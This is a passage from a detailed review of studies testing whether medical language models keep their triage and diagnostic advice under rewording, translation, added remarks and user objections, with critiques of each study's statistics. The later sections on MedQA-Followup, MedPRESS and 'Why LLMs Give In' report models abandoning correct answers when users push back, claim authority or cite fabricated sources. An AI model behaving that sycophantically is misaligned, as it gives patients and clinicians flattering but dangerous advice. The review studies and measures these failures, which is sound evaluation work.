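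Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. According to those answers, the share of patients whom a model wrongly switched to self-care rose by about four percentage points on average. Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so other errors must have become less common. In effect, the models under-triaged more and over-triaged less, which an accuracy score would not show. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test these models on exam questions but use them for different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

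Women fared worse than men on several measures. For example, after the researchers inserted extra spaces into the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. The researchers also removed all signs of gender and had each model predict it. The best model was right only 55% of the time, but the models' advice still differed between patients they predicted to be male and those they predicted to be female. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any cancer patient it had predicted to be female. This could mean that GPT-4 recommends less urgent care when it predicts that a patient is female, or that it tends to predict "male" when a case sounds urgent.

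In a second part of the study, Gourabathina and colleagues presented 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases in four formats: a written case, a conversation with one question, a longer conversation, and a summary of that conversation. They tested seven of the nine perturbations, leaving out the two changes of tone because clinicians had written these cases. The seven perturbations lowered diagnostic accuracy by about seven points on average. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for written cases and 7.6 for the longer conversations, figures that do not support the researchers' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

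Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. The nine rows for self-care advice average 7.7 points, but the paper prints 7.3, and other columns show larger gaps. A further test at temperature zero has a more serious problem. In the text, the researchers assume that identical runs never differ and report that rewording changed 24% of decisions, but the table lists 24% for the unchanged messages. If the table is right, colourful language added only 1.5 points to changes in self-care advice and capitals 0.2, while swapping gender added 8.5. Style would then have had little effect at temperature zero. The main results don't depend on this test, but they do depend on one small model that rewrote some of the messages, classified all the replies, and was also one of the four models tested. The researchers checked its output by hand.

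The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date for a product built on one of today's leading models. A hospital could still use the method to test its own system with a few hundred messages.

### Small open models in acute care

A newer experiment changed the instructions around a case instead of the patient's own words. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three models that a hospital could run on its own computers: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B. The models were given six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia developing into sepsis, and each unfolded in three stages within one conversation. Harada wrote a neutral prompt and 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, punctuation, tone, urgency, length, intended audience and tolerance of risk. None of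 the listed variant types changed the order of the facts.

At each stage the model had to spread probabilities over ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics, ordering a scan or transferring the patient to intensive care. Harada compared each answer with the answer to the neutral prompt in two ways. One was whether the most favoured action switched. The other was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets and *M* is their average, the distance is

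√(½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*))

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for sets with nothing in common. Its size can differ from what a check for a change in the favoured action would suggest. If a model's probabilities for intensive care and monitoring go from 60/40 to 40/60, the favoured action switches, but the distance is only 0.17. If they go from 95/5 to 65/35, the favoured action stays the same, but the distance is 0.33.

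Average distances ranged from 0.126 to 0.306 and were larger for actions than for diagnoses in every combination of model and system instructions. By the last stage, the favoured action had changed in between 25% and 58% of the variants. With basic instructions, Gemma switched in 4% of comparisons at the first stage and 39% at the third. Every variant revealed the same facts at each stage, so small differences between the model's early answers may have built up over the conversation.

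These rates cannot be compared with the MIT figures. Harada ran the whole benchmark three times but does not report how often the answer to the neutral prompt changed between runs, so the 25% to 58% includes ordinary variation. The published data should be enough to correct for this. The study also did not ask clinicians whether a switch mattered. A patient with sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and oxygen at once, so changing which one is the "top" action could be harmless. Harada therefore presents the results as evidence about stability, not patient safety.

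The results also show that developers can't rely much on telling a model to be consistent. A system prompt designed for stability reduced Gemma's switching at the last stage from 39% to 25%, but DeepSeek's rose from 47% to 53%. With gpt-oss, the share of answers in an unusable format at that stage rose from 27% to 40%. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that instructions to behave safely also brought limited and inconsistent improvements in MedGuard, a test of 16 models with 1,000 questions, including some with misspellings or everyday wording.

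Even a valid answer could contradict itself. At the last stage, Gemma's first-choice action was also the one it gave the highest probability only about 39% of the time. When the two differed, a doctor would get different advice from the same reply depending on whether a product displayed the first choice or the probabilities.

### When a "neutral" change carries information

This method works only if rewording leaves the right answer unchanged, which is hardest to ensure when the tone changes. Panic can be a symptom. Doctors take a sudden sense of doom seriously because it can accompany a heart attack or a severe allergic reaction. But a patient who worries about every ache may need reassurance more than another test. If the man with chest pain sounds terrified, a careful reply might well ask about his fear, but it should still tell him to call an ambulance.

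The MIT perturbations sometimes changed more than tone. In one example, "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash", which is weaker evidence of a rash. The instructions for colourful language were to use words such as "very" and "really", and a patient who is *very* short of breath is in more danger than one who is short of breath. Some changes in advice could therefore be reasonable.

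Colourful language produced the largest shift towards self-care in the table, which suggests that the models did not take stronger language as a sign of more severe illness. If they had, they should have recommended more care. The effect of unsure language is harder to interpret, because doubt about a symptom could justify waiting. Lowercase text and extra spaces give the clearest evidence that style alone affects the recommendations, because they contain no medical information but still moved patients towards self-care by 5.2 and 3.6 points.

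Gender is also difficult to change without changing the medical facts. One of the Reddit posts in the MIT study came from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asked when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. A widely used stroke-risk score for atrial fibrillation, the condition she asked about, adds a point for being female. Excluding ovarian and prostate cancer cases does not remove differences like this one.

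Changing a patient's social details can also change medically relevant facts. *Robust or Suggestible?* tested whether ChatGPT-4o and a medical version of Llama changed their predictions of drug side effects when a patient's housing, insurance, language or religion changed. It treats all of these details as clinically irrelevant, which is probably right for religion but not for housing or language. Someone without stable housing may have no refrigerator for insulin, and someone who reads little English may misunderstand the label, so these details can affect how safely a person uses a drug even if they do not affect its chemistry.

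MedGuard applies an even stricter rule. Its equity questions ask for a patient's risk of death or future healthcare costs, and a model passes only if its prediction stays the same when the patient's sex, race or ethnicity changes. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model exceeded 0.5. These scores are poor, but whether a changed prediction is an error depends on what the prediction is for. Sex helps to predict mortality, so changing the prediction with sex can be correct. A cost forecast can be accurate because it reflects that some groups receive less care, but it would then be a bad guide to who needs treatment.

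A practical solution is to show clinicians both versions of the message, without saying which is the original, and keep the pairs they would answer in the same way. If the clinicians disagree about a pair, the tester can still set a minimum standard for the model's replies to both versions, such as advising the patient to call an ambulance for a possible heart attack.

### Would a clinician recognise the test?

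A change can keep the right answer the same and still be one that no patient or doctor would make. Chang and colleagues checked their 33 studies for this, and counted questions containing wrong information as plausible if a clinician might ask them in routine work. They judged 11 studies plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. Of the 19, 15 involved deliberate deception, such as telling a model to defend an answer known to be wrong. Three used inputs that do not occur in practice, such as replacing medical terms with a blank marker where a real record would say "unknown". One changed a basic attribute of the patient.

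Experts from the relevant medical field took part in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those 19 were rated plausible. Three of the other 14 were also rated plausible. Experts from a different specialty helped design one of those three, and the other two had no expert involvement. Having a doctor on the team thus seems to help but doesn't guarantee a realistic test, though the numbers are small. The ratings are also a matter of judgment, and one of the 11 plausible studies is the reviewers' own.

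*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), whose first author is also Gourabathina, was the only study that failed for changing a patient's attributes. The reviewers' example of this fault is an instruction to swap the gender in a text, which no clinician would give. This objection seems too strict for the MIT experiment, where only the rewriting model received that instruction. The models under test received one ordinary message from a man or a woman, so each message was realistic even though the comparison was artificial.

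The typing errors are easier to criticize. Random insertion turned "past few days" into "pastV feWw days", and people rarely mistype that way. At a rate of 3% per character, about one five-letter word in seven contains an error, which is a lot even for someone typing in a hurry. Real misspelled messages, used with patients' permission, would make a better test.

### The same question in other languages

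Translation changes a message's wording more than any other kind of rewording, and it matters to far more patients than stray spaces do. *CLINIC*, a December 2025 benchmark, tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages, from English and Chinese to Hausa and Somali. GPT-4o wrote matching questions in each language from material on MedlinePlus, a US government health site with professional translations. The benchmark sorts the languages into three groups by how much text exists for training models.

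One part of the benchmark tested models on multiple-choice questions in formal wording and on the same questions reworded in everyday language. The table shows accuracy on both versions.

| Model | High-resource languages | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% → 75% | 60% → 59% | 59% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 80% | 61% → 61% | 45% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% → 77% | 64% → 63% | 63% → 63% |
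| DeepSeek-R1-Llama | 80% → 80% | 62% → 64% | 86% → 86% |

Everyday wording made almost no difference for any of the 13 models, but the language of the question made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80% of questions correctly in the high-resource language group and 45% in the low-resource group. A developer who tests only English paraphrases could therefore conclude that a product is robust and then release it to Somali speakers, for whom it is much less accurate. The small effect of everyday wording may be partly due to the test format, since the correct answer is always listed, and to GPT-4o's rewordings, which are tidier than a patient's own words.

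Poor translation might explain some of the gap between languages. Native speakers rated the Somali and Swahili questions at about 3.4 out of 5 and the English ones at 4.9. But French and Hindi, both in the high-resource group, received only 3.5 and 3.2, so translation quality does not follow the same pattern as accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Llama scored 86% in low-resource languages, far above every other model and higher than its own score in the high-resource group. *CLINIC* treats this as exceptional robustness, but it could be a mistake and needs checking.

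*CLINIC* measured two other kinds of robustness by comparing the text of the replies. A program called bge-m3 turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and a score near 1 means the replies are about similar things. In the consistency test, which adds a risk factor to a case and then cancels it, GPT-4o mini scored 0.781 in high-resource languages and 0.743 in low-resource ones. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.626 and 0.532.

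It is hard to draw conclusions about safety from these similarity scores. "Call an ambulance now" and "you do not need to call an ambulance now" share a topic and most of their words, so they can score as very similar even though the second could kill someone. Two safe replies can score lower because one is longer or explains more. A lower score could also come from variation between identical runs, which the score does not correct for, or from the comparison program working less well in Somali than in English.

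*CLINIC*'s consistency measure can reward a dangerous answer. In one example, *CLINIC* asks a model whether a man with no history of ulcers should take high-dose aspirin after a heart procedure, then asks again about the same man with several past bleeding ulcers. The advice should change, but a model that recommended high-dose aspirin both times would get a high consistency score, while one that changed its answer because of the bleeding risk would lose points.

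Another example is a misspelled question about whether a patient with badly failing kidneys should start high-dose metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid at that level of kidney function. Here a tester could drop text similarity and record whether each reply warns against the drug. Whether to warn is the same decision in all 15 languages, and the tester can count it, repeat it and correct it for chance, as the MIT team did with visits to a clinician.

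## Adding misleading details: the emergency triage test of ChatGPT Health

If the man with chest pain adds that a friend thinks it is only indigestion, the advice should still be to call an ambulance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such remarks changed the advice of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The researchers, mostly from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, collected their main results within four days of the launch. They used the product's own website, so the results describe the product as deployed and not just a model.

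### The cases and the correct answers

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as laboratory results, pulse and blood pressure. This made 60 vignettes, which are short written cases, here in the patient's own voice. For each one the product had to choose a letter:

- A: monitor at home
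- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The message also included instructions to give a short explanation and a confidence score, to use only the information given, and to pick a letter even if the product would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently set the correct level from clinical guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They gave one level to each of 30 "clear" vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for each of the other 30, the "edge" cases, such as C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg.

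### How a factorial design isolates one remark

The team varied four things in each vignette: whether the patient passed on a remark, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, whether the message described the patient as Black, and whether the patient was a man or a woman. A factorial design tests every combination. Here that meant 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each vignette and 960 messages, each sent once in a new conversation. For any one patient, the remark and the obstacle combine in four ways:

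| | No obstacle | Obstacle (insurance, transport or work) |
|---|---|---|
| **No remark** | The case alone | The case and the obstacle |
| **Remark** | The case and the remark | The case, the remark and the obstacle |

A tester finds the effect of the remark by comparing the bottom row with the top row. Both rows contain the same cases, patients and obstacles, so any difference must come from the remark or from random variation between runs, which tends to average out over many vignettes.

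The tester can then regroup the same replies by column to find the effect of the obstacle. With 480 replies to edge cases, each of the four comparisons has 240 replies in each group. Testing one factor at a time with groups of that size would take 1,200 replies. A factorial design can also show whether two factors interact, for example whether a friend's reassurance matters more when the patient cannot easily get to a doctor. Each of the study's eight planned tests covered only one factor by itself.

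### Errors by severity

The clear cases produced these results:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Replies | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

None of the patients who could have stayed at home were advised to go to an emergency department. Most of the over-triage in this group was by one level, to a scheduled visit. The over-triage rate was 95.3% when the messages left out objective findings and 34.4% when they included them. For one patient with a sore throat and a mild fever, all 16 replies recommended staying at home when the message included a negative strep test. Without the test result, 13 of 16 recommended seeing a doctor, often to get that test. Some physicians might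 give the same advice, so part of this over-triage may be reasonable caution.

The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies drew the most press coverage, but it comes from only two conditions. The product under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin, in five of 32. The other 27 ketoacidosis replies did tell the patient to go to the hospital, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the product did not do so for either condition.

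In the study's peer review file, one referee pointed out that sixteen versions of a case are hardly sixteen separate tests if the variations rarely change the product's answer. The results for the four vignettes imply a correlation of about 0.6 between replies to the same vignette. By the formula for repeated runs, the 64 replies therefore provide only about as much information as six independent ones, though this estimate is rough because there are so few vignettes.

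After the same referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 replies directed the patient to the emergency department. Pooling the old and new cases would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both figures depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

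Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. Its explanations for asthma fit this idea. In one reply, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing but still recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours. In others, it cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The idea remains a hypothesis because the study included only two such emergencies, and the product handled one of them fairly well.

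### What the added remarks changed

In edge cases, the recommended level shifted from its baseline in 3.3% of replies without a remark and 13.3% of replies with one, a fourfold increase. The paper's headline figure is an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but the odds ratio calculated directly from the totals is about 4.5. The published ratio compares versions of the same vignette, which gives a higher figure when a few vignettes shift easily and most never do.

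Most of the shifts were harmless by the study's own standard, since 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The direction of the shifts is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes family or friends who played down the symptoms, but according to the methods section some remarks were false alarms, and the published results combine the two kinds. Of all 40 shifts, including the eight without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care. The study therefore shows that other people's opinions can change the advice in borderline cases, but not how much reassurance alone delays care.

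In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13.4% of replies when the case included reassurance from friends and 17.9% when it did not. Chance could easily produce this difference, so the reassurance did not cause the missed emergencies.

Remarks had a larger effect on another model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) sent all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 through their programming interfaces. Claude recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a remark but in only one of the eight that included a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. This is one case, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance, so developers cannot assume that remarks affect only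 borderline cases.

Obstacles to care and demographic details had no statistically significant effect on ChatGPT Health's triage. Under-triage in the clear cases was 14.3% with an obstacle and 17.0% without. It was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men. The data are too sparse to rule out bias, because the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from eight percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, the product under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 28% of the time. The study's supplement shows that the messages stated race only for Black patients, so the study in fact compared patients described as Black with patients whose race was not stated.

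### The suicide-crisis message

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. The researchers recorded the banner separately from the triage letter. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man seeking help for suicidal thoughts mentioned a possible method. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 replies when the message also included normal blood results.

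A referee asked whether this would happen in other cases, so the team added five scenarios to the original two. The table shows how often the banner appeared.

| Scenario | With objective findings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a method mentioned | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First-ever suicidal thoughts under acute stress | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
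| Suicidal thoughts after losing a job | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after antidepressants failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Wish not to wake up, in worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Overall, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 replies (18%). Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern "paradoxically inverted" because the banner appeared more often for patients with active suicidal thoughts and no method (24%) than for those who mentioned a method (17%). "Erratic" describes the results better, because that gap depends entirely on the antidepressant scenario, and the researchers told the referees that they had found no systematic relationship with severity or objective findings.

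A good average would not excuse this behaviour, because a product that showed the banner in 95% of such conversations could still fail the same people every time, like System B in the example of repeated runs. Here, those people would be the ones who had pasted in normal blood results. Normal blood results do not make someone less likely to attempt suicide, so adding them should not affect whether the banner appears. Real conversations are also likely to include them, since ChatGPT Health invites users to connect their medical records, according to Medical Economics. A tester has to compare matched messages to find such a failure, as this study did.

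A reply could still help the patient when the banner was missing. In the first scenario, all 32 written replies recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as safe. The study counted only the banner, so a reply that gave the helpline's number in its own text would count as a miss. The test also used single messages, so it did not measure how a product responds when suicidal thoughts emerge during a long conversation.

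### How far OpenAI's objection reaches

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI also told CNBC that people are meant to use the product in continuing conversations, where they can ask follow-up questions and add context.

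Referees had raised similar concerns before publication. One suggested letting the product answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterwards. The researchers kept the letter answers because they made scoring unambiguous, and listed the choice as a limitation. They also argued that real messages contain less information and would probably produce worse results. Their data on emergencies do not support this, since under-triage was 56% with objective findings and 47% without, though the difference could be due to chance.

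Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the format directly. They gave the 60 vignettes, without remarks or obstacles, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Two language models graded the free-text answers by converting them to letters.

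| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answer format clearly matters, but the more natural format produced more apparent under-triage, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection implies. The effect reversed in a separate experiment with a different asthma case, where three models chose the emergency letter in 0% to 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time in free text. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also found effects in both directions in small open models. Changing which letter stood for which answer restored accuracy in the one model that did worse with letters.

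The 50% figure probably overstates the danger. Every reply graded as too low received a C ("within 24–48 hours"). For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The four-level scale has no option between C and "now", so graders often chose C. A physician reviewed two of the replies to the symptoms-only emergencies and judged both safe. Of all 720 free-text replies to the rewrites, 60% gave advice that depended on information the patient had not yet provided, and a one-message test ends before the patient can provide it.

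OpenAI is therefore right that the 51.6% figure is a poor measure of how often real users get dangerous advice. But the requirement to answer with a letter cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma vignette with objective findings, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option C in 13 of its 16 replies. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, which may partly explain the difference.

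A physician working on the replication also doubted that asthma patients who can still speak in full sentences must go to the emergency department. This doubt is more reasonable for the version that gives only symptoms, because the other version also includes low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing US and British asthma guidelines, treat these results as signs of impending respiratory failure.

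The objection is even weaker against the findings about remarks and the crisis banner. The product had to choose a letter in both conditions of each comparison, so that requirement alone cannot explain the differences.

Forcing a chatbot to answer with a letter does not always lead to under-triage, either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar four-letter scale with 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, and in 97% of all their errors they recommended more urgent care than was needed. The instructions given to the chatbots described the task as psychiatric triage, which may have made them more cautious than a consumer product would be.

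Conversation would help only if the product asked for the facts it lacked. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) revealed patients' information in stages and let 11 models answer freely, with a brief instruction to be safe and practical. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of replies, and they often recommended care too early. Recommending care too early is usually safer than missing an emergency, but the low rate of asking weakens the argument that follow-up questions would correct the errors. The patient's next message did not depend on what the model had asked, so *CARE-Bench* does not establish how a real conversation would end.

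### Later versions

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that it continuously updates the model. In July 2026 the company announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Health in ChatGPT appears to succeed the product that the Mount Sinai team tested.

No one seems to have published a retest of either version. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not run one because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, where they work. The January results may therefore no longer describe what users see. The results for newer models do not show whether OpenAI has fixed the banner, because it is part of the product around the model.

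A retest would not take much work. Ramaswamy and colleagues have published their prompts and replies, and five people collected the original 960 replies in three days. A better test would include more emergency conditions, repeat each message, and report reassuring and alarming remarks separately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that ChatGPT Health can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

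## Challenging a correct answer: MedQA-Followup

In the ChatGPT Health test, the friend's opinion came with the symptoms. It could also come later, after the system has told the man with chest pain to call an ambulance. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep a correct answer when the user then objects. Its benchmark, MedQA-Followup, uses 1,273 questions from MedQA, the licensing-exam set Okonkwo and colleagues used to count Fable 5's refusals.

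### A question, an answer and an objection

Each conversation starts with an unchanged exam question and its four options. The model reasons step by step and picks a letter. The user then sends a follow-up, and the model picks a letter again with the whole conversation in view. The researchers wrote 14 follow-ups:

- Five are neutral requests to reconsider, such as double-checking the reasoning.
- Five suggest a randomly chosen wrong letter. They attribute it to a senior clinician, several colleagues, a similar recent case, an automatic answer checker, or the clinician and colleagues together.
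- Four supply misleading text that GPT-4.1 wrote for the particular question, four to ten sentences long. Two of these share a text that supports the most plausible wrong option. One presents it as background and the other as information the user has found. Another follow-up argues for a diagnosis that is not among the options, and the last argues that the case lacks the information needed to reach the correct answer.

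Manczak and colleagues distinguish shallow robustness, which is resisting misleading material in the first message, from deep robustness, which is keeping a correct answer when someone challenges it later in the conversation. They also separate direct interventions, which propose a wrong answer, from indirect ones, which supply context or ask the model to reconsider without naming an answer.

For shallow robustness, they reran two earlier tests. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, which adds a cue to the exam question itself, such as the patient's own diagnosis. GPT-4 resisted these cues best of the six models tested in that paper. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) made the wrong options more tempting.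 Its program finds the medical terms from the question and answer in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the links between them, then follows the links to build lines of reasoning that lead to a wrong option.

The distractor test is a doubtful measure of robustness because more plausible wrong options make a question harder, and a good doctor would probably score lower too.

### What changed the models' answers

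The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MedGemma is Google's family of medical models, here with 27 billion and four billion parameters.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 84.7 | 64.2 |
| *In the first message* | | | | | |
| Wrong suggestion (average of seven) | 89.3 | 92.1 | 89.6 | 78.8 | 53.1 |
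| More tempting wrong options | 80.0 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 56.1 |
| *In the follow-up* | | | | | |
| Neutral request (average of five) | 84.6 | 92.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 64.1 |
| Wrong suggestion (average of five) | 48.6 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Misleading text as background | 29.9 | 49.0 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 20.7 |
| Same text as retrieved material | 13.5 | 47.8 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 24.4 |
| Case for a diagnosis not listed | 73.4 | 77.8 | 64.6 | 79.3 | 54.0 |
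| Claim that information is missing | 65.7 | 72.4 | 67.6 | 83.6 | 61.0 |

Wrong suggestions in the first message barely affected Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Misleading text in the follow-up cut GPT-4.1's accuracy by about half and reduced Claude's to 13.5%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the text was steering Claude towards wrong answers.

The way the user introduced the text also affected Claude's score. It was 16 points lower when the user claimed to have found the information and asked for a final answer than when the user offered the same text as background. The paper calls this "RAG style", after retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model retrieved documents), but no search took place and the text came in a user's message. Many real products add the documents before the model first answers, so the result may not carry over to them. Prompt injection through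 such documents is a separate problem.

GPT-4.1 did worse after longer texts. In one question, a man with bladder cancer loses his hearing after chemotherapy, and the correct answer is the mechanism by which the drug cisplatin damages DNA. GPT-4.1 kept this answer after one or ten sentences about another drug, doxorubicin, but changed it after 20. The researchers had told the model that wrote the texts to include only factual information, but the first sentence says that doxorubicin can damage hearing. Doctors know the drug mainly for damaging the heart. The paper doesn't mention clinicians checking the texts.

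The most surprising result was the drop in Claude's accuracy after a request that was meant to be neutral. When the user asked Claude to check for assumptions that went beyond the question, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.6%, a net loss of about 275 correct answers. A request to double-check reduced it to 81.5%. Manczak and colleagues write that these control requests produced "little to no deviation", which is true of the other four models but not of Claude.

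Chang and colleagues' standard of plausibility applies here too. An automatic answer checker is a feature of exams and is less plausible in a hospital than a senior clinician's opinion, which is common there. Of the five suggestions, the answer checker lowered accuracy the most, to 31.7% for Claude and 40.1% for MedGemma 27B. Without it, MedGemma 27B's average accuracy after a wrong suggestion would rise from 69.1% to about 76%.

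### Does it matter when the objection comes?

Manczak and colleagues conclude that deep robustness is much weaker than shallow robustness. But their comparison changes both the timing and the content of the challenge, because they never put the misleading texts in the first message. Wrong suggestions appeared in both places, though in different words. When the wrong suggestion was based on a similar recent case, Claude scored 88.3% if it came in the first message and 34.0% if it came in the follow-up. GPT-4.1 scored 92.2% and 87.2%, and MedGemma 27B scored 76.8% and 77.5%. Timing seems to have mattered a great deal for Claude and little for the other two models.

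*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested five open models on 500 consumer health questions, which they answered in their own words, with the same false claim placed either in the first message or after a correct answer. The models adopted the claim in 2.5% of conversations when it came first and 7.0% when it came later. The true effect of timing may be larger, because the 7.0% covers only questions the model had just answered correctly, where it should have been less likely to give in.

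After an initial answer, the odds that a model gave in to an objection were 2.6 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson.

In Ping and colleagues' study, invented evidence had the opposite effect to the one in MedQA-Followup. The models gave in less often when users backed a late objection with several fake sources (5.7%) than when users offered no evidence (8.7%). Fake sources in the first message made the models give in more often. In their written reasoning, the models also examined fake sources more closely when the sources came after an answer. The studies may conflict because they used different types of evidence. Ping and colleagues' users cited articles and guidelines that did not exist, whereas in MedQA-Followup GPT-4.1 wrote arguments about the details of the case.

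### Repeated objections

Manczak and colleagues also sent several challenges in a row, such as a senior clinician's opinion, then colleagues' opinions, then a misleading text. In the worst case, the model would get wrong every question that any of these challenges had made it get wrong when sent alone. In 85% of combinations, accuracy fell by less than this.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong after one challenge and 70% wrong after another, with 80% of the questions missed in at least one of the two cases. If it gets 75% wrong after both challenges together, the combination counts as milder than expected, even though it did more harm than either challenge alone. More reassuringly, models were more accurate after most sequences of three challenges than after the most damaging single challenge. But most models did worse when a senior clinician's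 opinion was followed by text presented as retrieved material.

A patient's persistence had a clearer effect in *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), which uses 600 conversations in which a patient argues for an unsafe belief over five messages. Across 20 models, 5.9% of replies to the opening message agreed with the belief. The figure rose to 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience. It fell to 39.0% when the patient mentioned friends and family, mainly because more replies became ambiguous, then reached 75.7% after a final demand for agreement. Each message used a different and more forceful argument, so the study can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the argument. Most were open models, many of them small. GPT-5.4 mini did best but still agreed at least once in half of its conversations.

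### What the system prompt changed

The main results for the GPT and Claude models come from runs with a short system prompt that told the model to give physicians truthful advice and to beware of sharing their blind spots. The researchers repeated the test without this prompt and report "very similar trends". The averages support this, but some individual results changed a lot.

| | Claude Sonnet 4, with prompt | Without | GPT-4.1, with prompt | Without |
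|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 91.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Check assumptions | 69.6 | 83.1 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
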